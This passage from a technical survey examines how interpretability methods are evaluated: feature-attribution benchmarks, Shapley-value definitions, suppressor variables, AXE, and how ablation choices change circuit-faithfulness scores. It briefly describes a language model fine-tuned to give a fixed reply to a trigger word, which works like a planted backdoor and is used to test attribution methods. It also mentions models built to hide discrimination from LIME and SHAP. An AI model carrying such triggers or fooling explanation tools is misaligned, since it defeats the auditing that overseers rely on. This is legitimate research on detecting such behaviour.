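| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling swap ranks in both tests when a trained network replaces the hand-written one. But the gap between them on the trained networks is smaller than the variation between training runs, so they are practically tied. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancelling over many neurons, so the gradient rarely vanishes completely. If so, the large gap on the hand-written network partly reflects how its designers wired it.

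Some of the errors don't depend on a debatable definition. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, yet their errors on the hand-written cancelling network are 0.470 and 0.055, so at least one must be inaccurate. Another test has inputs that cannot affect the prediction because they add the same amount to every class. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, gave these inputs so much attribution that its error was 62.9. When Lee and colleagues followed the original DeepLIFT paper's instructions for such outputs, the error fell to zero.

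### Rankings across the three benchmarks

Nobody has run all three benchmarks on the same models, so comparisons between them are rough. Grad-CAM does well on both BAM and mosaics, where the correct region is a large part of the image and a coarse heatmap loses little. This may favour Grad-CAM, as ROAD also seems to. SmoothGrad scores higher than integrated gradients on BAM's model contrast but has a lower average Focus in all 12 mosaic experiments.

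LIME beats integrated gradients in all six mosaic experiments that include both. On the hand-written networks for logical AND, logical OR and the changed weight, integrated gradients has no error and LIME does. The results differ partly because mosaics test whether attribution falls in the correct half of an image, while the hand-written networks test whether each attribution value is exactly right relative to an input of zero.

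Sometimes the scores change but the ranking of methods does not. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small language model to give a fixed reply to any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions always gave the reply when the word appeared, but one was fine-tuned more aggressively. A method that removes one word at a time and records the effect scored 0.078 on the milder version and 1.000 on the other, yet all five methods tested ranked in the same order on both.

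### True to the model or true to the data

A planted feature is in the data, but the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds and counted attribution as correct if it fell on the shape. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients placed 95% of its attribution for a convolutional network on the shape. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 53%, although the network was more accurate. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use the background. If so, the score fell because the heatmaps correctly reflected a change in the model.

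Only 68% of the attribution for a vision transformer fell on the shape, even with balanced backgrounds. The score can't distinguish whether the model used the background or the heatmaps were wrong.

The problem is clearest when two planted features always occur together. Suppose half the images in a dataset have both a red square (x₁ = 1) and a blue border (x₂ = 1), and the other half have neither. The three models below give identical outputs on every image in the dataset. The table shows the Shapley values for an image with both features, under the two definitions that Chen and colleagues call "true to the model" and "true to the data".

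| Model | True to the model: x₁, x₂ | True to the data: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

For a linear model with weights β, the first definition gives each input a credit of β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is that input's average. The second definition splits the credit equally, as it did for income and rent, because the output can be predicted from either input alone. The designer can plant both features but cannot tell from the data which model will result from training, so an answer key with only the square in it would be wrong for the second model.

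The results of Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which each definition did better once, also depended on the reference. For loan applicants, they replaced features with each feature's average value, in order of attribution, and measured how fast the predicted risk fell. For a linear model, the first definition gives exactly the change this replacement causes, so it was almost certain to do better.

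For biological discovery, they planted the answer by simulating a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. The second definition recovered more of the 40 when the model was a lasso, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. They then tried an elastic net and found that the model itself could share credit among correlated genes by spreading its weights over them. A method's score on the planted genes therefore depended partly on how they had trained the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two definitions as controversial.

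### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues build on a 2014 analysis by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. They give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex.

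In a simple version, the target is a signal s, and r is independent noise with the same variance:

$$x_1=s+r,\qquad x_2=r,\qquad y=s$$

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the target perfectly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, even though x₂ alone carries no information about y. Suppose s = 2 and r = 1, so the inputs are 3 and 1 and the output is 2. If s and r are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, three definitions of importance give different results.

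| Definition | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, true to the model | 3 | −1 |
| Shapley value, true to the data | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

The second row averages the contribution of x₂ over the two orders in which someone could learn the inputs. Someone who learns only x₂ still expects an output of 0, so x₂ contributes 0 when it comes first. Someone who learns only x₁ = 3 expects 1.5, since half the variance of x₁ is noise. Learning x₂ then raises the expectation to 2, so x₂ contributes 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.25. Being true to the data in this sense therefore still gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution, and even changes its sign.

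Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically dependent on the target, which excludes x₂. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic images with this structure and found that most of the attribution methods they tested, including LIME, SHAP and LRP, could not distinguish suppressors from important pixels. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that several methods also credit the suppressor in the two-input case. According to the paper, keeping only the top-ranked features usually doesn't solve the problem.

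Their definition suits a researcher looking for causes or correlates of a disease, who would be misled by a high attribution for sex. It doesn't suit an auditor who asks whether changing a patient's recorded sex would change the diagnosis, because it would. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that high importance for a protected attribute doesn't necessarily mean the model "uses" it, because the model may only be removing related variance from other inputs. But that is still a use of the attribute, and an auditor may need to know about it.

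In the reverse case, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index. True-to-the-data Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with inputs the model used. The dummy axiom, a common rule for attributions, requires zero credit for any input that never affects the output. This axiom rules out credit for body mass index but allows it for the suppressor, while the rule proposed by Wilming and colleagues does the opposite.

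An answer key derived from the data alone also has the same flaw as a region marked by people, because it doesn't depend on which model is under study. In the suppressor example, the key is the same for a model that computes x₁ − x₂ as for one that uses x₁ alone. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply this objection to models that reach similar predictions in different ways in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. Wilming and colleagues offer their rule only as a necessary condition for importance, so it can show that an attribution is misleading about the disease but not that it is faithful to the model.

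### AXE

Rawal and colleagues reject planted answers for this reason. They also reject perturbation tests, partly because these depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features ranked as important are enough to recover the model's prediction. For each input, the evaluator takes the n features with the largest absolute attributions and finds the k inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features. The evaluator then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original input. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over the dataset.

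The printed algorithm does not exclude the input from its own neighbours. An implementation has to exclude it, because otherwise nearly every explanation would score 1 when k = 1.

In one example, Rawal and colleagues compared four explanations of a single diabetes prediction, using four features and five neighbours. The gradient scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, integrated gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. Each 0.2 difference reflects a single neighbour, so this ranking is fragile.

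Their main experiment used models that discriminate by race or sex on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. This makes LIME or SHAP rank a harmless feature as the most important. In all ten tests, AXE gave higher scores to explanations that ranked the protected attribute first than to those that ranked the harmless feature first. A perturbation score based on changing the important features failed three of the tests, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed seven. This is strong evidence that AXE resists this kind of deception. However, the test also relies on a planted answer, and a favourable one, since a single feature determines the prediction on real data.

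AXE doesn't require choosing how to alter an input, but it does require choosing what counts as recovering a prediction. It uses only the model's outputs on the dataset, so it can't distinguish features the model uses from features that correlate with them. In the lending example, an explanation that ranks rent first would score as well as one that ranks income first. In the red square example, any given explanation would also get the same score for the models x₁ and x₂. Rawal and colleagues want evaluations to reveal such differences between models, but AXE can do so only if the models' predictions differ somewhere in the dataset.

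AXE's scores also depend on the number of features, n. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 when x₁ − x₂ is positive in the suppressor example, and a third input, x₃, is pure noise. With n = 1 and plenty of data, ranking x₁ first scores about 0.75 and ranking x₂ first scores about 0.5, so AXE penalises putting the suppressor first. With n = 2, the pair x₁ and x₂ scores nearly 1, while x₁ and x₃ score about 0.75, so AXE rewards including the suppressor. Rawal and colleagues also suggest combining the scores for all values of n, which avoids choosing a single value but mixes the penalty with the reward.

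## Circuits whose correct answer depends on the ablation

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output is preserved. Each ablated activation needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can change which circuit passes.

The most studied task is completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to". The correct next word is "Anna", the indirect object. The model has to detect that Tom's name appears twice and output the other name.

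### Replacement values, nodes and edges

Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0. Mean ablation uses its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses its value on one other input. Suppose a component outputs 7 on a sentence about Anna and Tom, 5 on average over similar sentences, and 4 on one sentence about other people. The three ablations replace the 7 with 0, 5 and 4. Part of the output may be the same for all these sentences, such as a signal that the next word is a name. Zero ablation destroys that signal, while the other two keep it and remove only what varies between sentences.

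The replacement inputs determine what counts as varying. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes a circuit for this task in the language model GPT-2 small, uses averages from sentences with three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the model has to work out. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the usual average, so Wang and colleagues decided against it.

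Researchers also choose between ablating nodes and ablating edges. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is made of attention heads and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process each position in the text separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components receive. Node ablation replaces a component's output for all later components, while edge ablation replaces it for just one. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, and connects A to B but not to C. A node-level test leaves A's output intact for both B and C, so it can't check the claim that C doesn't depend on A. An edge-level test can check it by replacing A's output only for C.

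### A program compiled into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know exactly what the compiled model computes, so they should know which circuit is correct.

One compiled model, X-Proportion, outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the list a, x, b, x it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP first marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The head also has a direct edge from the input, but it uses this edge only for each token's position, which determines which tokens to include in the average.

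Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked whether that edge belongs in the circuit. Under resample ablation, the edge carries values from another list. The third token of that list may be a different letter, but it is still in third place, so the head gets the same positions, the output doesn't change, and the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the head can no longer select which tokens to average, and the circuit needs the edge. The same program has a different correct circuit under each ablation.

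This matters because *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) used X-Proportion to test algorithms that search for circuits. The paper's own algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose ablation changes the result by less than a threshold. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components it can ablate without changing the output much, and HISP estimates each component's importance from gradients. The answer key included the direct edge, which the circuit needs under zero ablation, but the main experiments ran the algorithms with resample ablation.

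The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for recovering the edges in the answer key. The table also includes the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues found by replacing activations with values from other sentences.

| Answer key | Ablation used in the search | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | Resample | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| X-Proportion | Zero | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
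| Indirect object | Resample | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Indirect object | Zero | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |

ACDC and SP both do better when the search uses the same kind of ablation as the reference circuit. On the indirect-object circuit, a mismatch drops ACDC from first place to second, well behind HISP. HISP's scores hardly change, and in seven of the eight comparisons that Conmy and colleagues report, they are identical to three decimals under both ablations. This is odd because HISP's formula depends on the replacement value.

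Miller and colleagues kept resample ablation but changed the reference circuit to the one that this ablation requires. All three algorithms then perfectly recovered the circuits for X-Proportion and for a second compiled model, which reverses a list. The new reference circuit is the natural explanation for ACDC's improvement. Miller and colleagues also rewrote SP and HISP to score edges directly, which may account for part of those two algorithms' improvement. The original versions scored whole components and kept every edge between two important components, even if the edge was unnecessary.

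Conmy and colleagues report randomising the position codes in the replacement lists because the search otherwise missed components that depend only on position. In principle, varying the positions puts the direct edge back in the circuit even under resample ablation. The correct circuit therefore depends on what the replacement inputs have in common with the originals, as well as on the type of ablation. It is unclear why ACDC still fell short of the answer key.

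### The 87% circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some detect that a name is repeated, others direct later heads away from that name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that work against the correct answer.

A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. For a prompt x, let d_M(x) be this difference in the full model and d_C(x) the difference after ablating everything outside the circuit. The score is

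$$\text{logit difference recovered}=100\%\times\frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}$$

The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56 and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues ablated nodes using mean values and specified the positions in the sentence where each head mattered. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and several others.

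| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate nodes | Ablate edges | Much higher |
| Mean values | Resampled values | Lower |
| Specify positions | Ignore positions | Lower |
| About seven sentences per template for the mean | More sentences | Higher |
| Ratio of the averages | Average of the ratios | Much higher |

The drop from mean to resampled values was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The score was also higher for sentences where the repeated name came first than for those where it came second.

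Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates edges and specifies positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, apparently because the circuit leaves out connections that reduce the full model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues point out that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

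The same change can also make a circuit look much worse. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found a circuit in a four-layer model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. The full model's average logit difference was 0.48. When Conmy and colleagues ablated the rest of the model with values from other inputs, the difference fell to −0.62 if they kept all the connections between the circuit's eight heads, and to −1.6 if they kept only the edges that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed. The circuit did much better when Miller and colleagues ablated edges with mean values.

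### Averaging the ratios or taking the ratio of the averages

The last row of the table involves no change to the model at all. Suppose there are only two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recovered | 50% | 200% | 125% |

Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which here gives 2/2.5, or 80%, and makes the circuit look too weak. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 125%, which makes it look too strong.

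Dividing the averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 200% = 80%. Averaging the percentages weights every prompt equally, so a prompt where the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so dividing the averages is the safer summary.

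However, the ratio of the averages can hide large errors that cancel out. If the circuit's differences were 1 and 4 instead of 2 and 2, the ratio would be 100%, although the circuit recovers 25% on one prompt and 400% on the other. Scores for single prompts on the indirect-object task varied widely. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### When the ranking changes

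A circuit's score matters less if every circuit's score moves together. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the hand-found indirect-object circuit alongside circuits from three search algorithms. They added optimal ablation, which replaces each activation with a constant chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. Their score also corrects for what remains when everything is ablated. If m is the average logit difference of the circuit C, the full model M or the empty circuit ∅, it is

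$$\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m_M-m_\varnothing}$$

A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than ablating everything.

| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

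The circuits rank differently under the two ablations. Edge Pruning's score is the furthest of the four from 1 under mean ablation and the closest under resample ablation, while the hand-found circuit falls from second place to last. The comparison under resample ablation is slightly unfair, because Zhang and colleagues picked the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits partly for scoring at least 0.85 under that ablation on separate data. But the Python circuit shows a similar reversal. The hand-found version scored 1.017 under mean ablation and 0.765 under resample ablation, while one of the ACDC circuits scored 0.729 and 0.918.

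Some conclusions survive a change of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models and measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated those circuits. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Their main finding also held under both ablations. For circuits from EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit, by 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation.

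One reason for this stability may be that Li and Subramani removed a small part of the model and left the rest running. The usual circuit test removes nearly everything, so the remaining components receive mostly replacement values. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that results from this kind of test varied more when the replacement values were zeros than when they were means. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads, labelled "near-zero", preserved 69.9% of the accuracy, although removing those same heads reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere with the task.

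Similar scores under two ablations also don't show that two circuits are the same. On the indirect-object task, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that an algorithm called CD-T found a circuit that scored 0.89 with patching and 1.00 with zero ablation but shared no heads with Wang and colleagues' circuit. CD-T's circuit consisted of three heads and all twelve of GPT-2 small's MLPs. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP untouched when they tested their circuit, so the two differ only in their heads.

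### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Under zero ablation, the circuit must include everything the model needs to name Anna, including the parts that predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to include the parts that choose between the names. On this view, nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation.

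This account fits X-Proportion well. Both ablations work as intended there and still give different results for the direct edge, so they measure different things and neither result is an error. But researchers scored algorithms that used one ablation against the circuit that is correct under the other, which made methods capable of perfect recovery look mediocre.

The same defence is weaker for the indirect-object circuit. No one is asking how many sentences go into the average, and if the score keeps rising as researchers add sentences, the smaller sample gave a poor estimate. Researchers also aren't entirely free to choose between nodes and edges. Miller and colleagues themselves say that a circuit specified by its edges should be tested at the edge level.

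When mean and resample ablation draw on the same sentences, both keep what is constant across those sentences and remove what varies. If the rest of the model were linear, the average logit difference over many resampled sentences would equal the logit difference under mean ablation. Assuming Zhang and colleagues used enough sentences, the gap between 0.956 and 0.644 must therefore come mostly from the model's nonlinear response to the replacement values. An average of many activations may be unlike anything the model normally produces, whereas a resampled activation is realistic but carries information about the wrong sentence.

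That information can determine the result. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with mean values gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampled values gave 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered with that sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resampled values. It was meant only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this score doesn't refute it. Resample ablation tests whether a circuit can outweigh evidence for a wrong answer, while mean ablation tests whether it is enough when the rest of the model provides no evidence either way. Researchers could reasonably use either test, provided they say which.

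Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, also replaces activations inside the circuit. If someone claims that a component detects even numbers, the test replaces its activation with one from a different even number, and the output should stay the same. This checks the explanation of what each component does as well as which components are in the circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation to validate circuits in models trained to have few connections, and acknowledges that these circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

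### Ablating or steering a feature

Researchers can also test a feature by steering, which means adding to its activation instead of ablating it. The two interventions could legitimately give different results, because ablating an inactive feature does nothing, but steering can switch it on and reveal what it would do.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried both on sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to rate each feature's importance to the classifiers. For the reference, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

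On 20 randomly chosen features, the results seem to depend heavily on the intervention. SHAP's ratings for the neural network had a rank correlation of −0.298 with the size of the effect under steering and 0.194 under ablation. The linear classifier's weights had a correlation of −0.011 with the direction of the effect under steering and 0.448 under ablation. Only the last of these correlations was statistically significant, and barely so.

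When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered all 116 features that passed their filters, the two steering correlations became 0.210 and 0.356, close to the earlier ablation results. The apparent reversals were therefore probably an accident of using only 20 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not report ablation results for all 116 features, which are needed to compare the two references properly.

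## Circuits that score higher but reproduce the model less well

Search algorithms such as ACDC build circuits by keeping whatever scores well under an ablation. If the score is misleading, the algorithm may discard a good circuit for a worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this could happen by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size.

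They used four language-model tasks with published circuits. Three are the indirect-object task, filling in argument names in Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. In the fourth, Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose two digits above 32.

They added ten tasks from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of transformers with planted circuits. Gupta and colleagues built it because compiled transformers are unrealistic, with most of their weights equal to zero. They instead trained 86 small transformers by gradient descent while forcing each to follow a known circuit, usually one from a compiled program. During training, they repeatedly applied resample ablation to a component. The output had to change as the program's would if the component belonged to the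 circuit, and stay the same otherwise.

### KL divergence and answer agreement

Geng and colleagues' main score compares probabilities. For a given prompt, the full model M gives each possible next token y a probability p_M(y), and the circuit C, with everything else ablated, gives it p_C(y). The KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_C)=\sum_y p_M(y)\ln\frac{p_M(y)}{p_C(y)}$$

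It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and becomes large when the circuit gives a low probability to a token to which the model gives a high one. Geng and colleagues average it over 100 prompts, and a circuit with a lower average counts as more faithful.

The second measure is answer agreement, the share of cases where the circuit's top answer matches the model's, even when the model is wrong. They measure it on 100 other prompts, always under resample ablation, and run each prompt three times with replacement values from different prompts. For Greater-Than, they instead count any valid later year as correct, so the measure shows whether the circuit can do the task, not whether it matches the model.

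KL misranks a pair of circuits if it gives the better score to the one with lower agreement.

### Frequent misrankings and their cost

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits without a search algorithm. They took each published or planted circuit and replaced some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with others from the rest of the model. Agreement fell as they replaced more. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 99.0% after one replacement and 47.7% after the largest number, which suggests that agreement is sensitive to damage to a circuit.

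When they compared these edited circuits with one another under resample ablation, KL misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs on the four language-model tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when they calculated KL under zero ablation. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better KL score had an accuracy 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

The second experiment used four search algorithms, run 30 times on each task. They were ACDC; a version of SP that scores edges; EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge; and EAP-IG, which improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the original and the replacement. On the language-model tasks, KL under resample ablation misranked 13.2% of the pairs for SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

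These rates include pairs of circuits that are nearly equal. The table, calculated from the counts Geng and colleagues report for the four language-model tasks, separates out the misrankings in which the higher-scoring circuit's agreement is at least 5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

| Circuits | Ablation used for KL | Pairs misranked | Misranked at a cost of 5 points or more |
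|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Edited | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Edited | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| From search algorithms | Resample | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| From search algorithms | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| From search algorithms | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Under resample ablation, misrankings among the search algorithms' circuits are common but usually small. The median difference in how often the two circuits matched the model was 0.67 points, which on most of these tasks is two answers out of 300. A difference this small could easily be chance. Suppose there are ten answers on which only one of the two circuits matches the model, and they split six to four. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 75% of the time, so another 100 prompts might well reverse the order.

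Apart from ties, even an excellent score will misrank two equally good circuits about half the time. Repeated runs of one search algorithm tend to find circuits of similar quality, which probably helps explain why misranking was more common among the algorithms' circuits than among the edited ones. For Greater-Than, EAP-IG's 30 circuits had an average accuracy of 99.7%, and KL misranked 23% of the pairs.

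KL under resample ablation did even better when one circuit in the pair was the published or planted one. Over all 14 tasks in the first experiment, it misranked 81 of 2,399 such pairs, and none of these errors lost 5 points or more.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Ablating components outside a circuit changes the signals that reach the components inside it, so they no longer compute under normal conditions. For example, a head in the circuit may work only when a component outside the circuit supplies a steady signal of 5. Zero ablation removes that signal, and the head fails. A circuit that does the task less well but doesn't need the signal can then score higher.

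To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search algorithms' circuits. In each pair, the circuit that KL ranked higher had agreement at least 0.5 points lower, and the misranking recurred on new prompts. They then restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model, looking for a set that would make KL rank the circuit with higher agreement first. They found one for 96 of the 100 pairs, and it also worked on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections in all.

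This is good evidence that the KL rankings of these pairs depend on the replacement signals, and often on only a few of them. It is weaker evidence that the signals had made the original rankings wrong, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing the ranking, 50 attempts would reverse about 95% of them. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. An informative control would run the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs, trying to make KL favour the worse circuit. If that succeeded just as often, the experiment would show only that restoring signals can reorder similar circuits. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may perform part of the computation that the circuit is supposed to perform.

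Distortion also can't by itself explain why KL and answer agreement disagree when KL uses resample ablation, because both measures then use the same kind of replacement signals and any distortion affects both. In the restoration experiment, Geng and colleagues recalculated KL with the restored signals but deliberately kept the original agreement scores, so the results don't show which circuit would match the model's answers more often with the restored signals.

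For KL under zero ablation, context distortion is a more natural explanation, because the two measures then put the circuit in different conditions. This also means the 53.4% on Greater-Than reflects a disagreement between two ablations. If Geng and colleagues had measured agreement under zero ablation, KL under resample ablation might have looked unreliable instead.

The formula also affects which ablation looks worst. Geng and colleagues repeated the analysis using the circuit's logit difference instead of KL. The table shows how often each score misranked an edited circuit relative to the published one on the indirect-object task.

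| Score | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Logit difference | 2.2% | 5.0% | 78.9% |

Someone who looked only at KL would avoid mean ablation, and someone who looked only at the logit difference would avoid zero ablation.

On one InterpBench task, KL under zero ablation misranked 72% of the edited circuits against the planted one, with an average loss of 61 points. This result doesn't settle which ablation is right, because Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models with resample ablation. They point out that a component outside the planted circuit can still add a constant to the output. Zero ablation removes this constant, so the planted circuit may then give wrong answers.

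### Disagreement without an error

KL and answer agreement would sometimes disagree even with the same ablation and unlimited prompts. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers.

| | First answer | Second answer | KL from the model | Same top answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Circuit A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Circuit B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.007 | No |

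Circuit B reproduces the model's uncertainty almost exactly but narrowly gives the other answer. Circuit A gives the model's answer with far too much confidence. B is better for studying why the model is unsure, and A is better for predicting what it will answer. Neither measure is wrong, yet KL would be counted as misranking the circuits. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures may rank circuits differently, and ask whether following KL leads to substantial losses in practice.

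Some of the losses they found are large, and near-ties like this one can't explain them on tasks where the model is usually confident. But a large loss doesn't prove that KL is wrong either, because KL can penalise one extreme error more than several mild ones. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 prompts, and two circuits match it on all but a few. The first lowers the probability to 0.45 on ten prompts, so its agreement is 90% and its average KL is 0.066. The second lowers it to 0.0001 on one prompt, so its agreement is 99% and its average KL is 0.088. The first circuit scores better on KL, although its agreement is 9 points lower. Whether that ranking is wrong depends on how much an extreme error matters.

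Whatever caused the losses, they matter to anyone who needs a circuit that gives the model's answers, and the simplest remedy is to select circuits by agreement with the model. But agreement doesn't show that a circuit works the way the model does, as Geng and colleagues note. On the Python task, the published circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time, and three of the four search algorithms found circuits with slightly higher average agreement. Higher agreement alone doesn't make those circuits better accounts of the mechanism. Reporting both measures at least lets readers see the choice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does this by giving KL and answer accuracy separately.

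### MIB's two scores

Researchers also use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task, and others want to find every component that affects its behaviour, including those that work against the right answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores each goal separately.

Both scores start from the corrected logit difference described in the previous section, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. Let f(C_k) be its value for a circuit containing a share k of the model's edges. The two scores are the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better, and the circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better:

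$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Mueller and colleagues estimate these areas from ten circuit sizes, so a method's score doesn't depend on one arbitrary size. Suppose one method's circuits have an f of 1.5 at nearly every size, and another's have 0.9. The first method has a CPR of about 1.5 and a CMD of about 0.5, while the second has a CPR of about 0.9 and a CMD of about 0.1. The first method is better at finding circuits that do the task, but the second method's circuits behave more like the model.

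Mueller and colleagues found broadly similar rankings under the two scores. A version of EAP-IG that averages gradients between two inputs was the best method on average under both. But the rankings can differ a lot on individual tasks. The table gives results for the language model Llama-3.1 8B on the indirect-object task and on simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. NAP is a version of EAP that scores neurons instead of edges. Information flow routes compares activations without intervening on the model.

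| Method | Indirect object, CPR | Indirect object, CMD | Multiple choice, CPR | Multiple choice, CMD |
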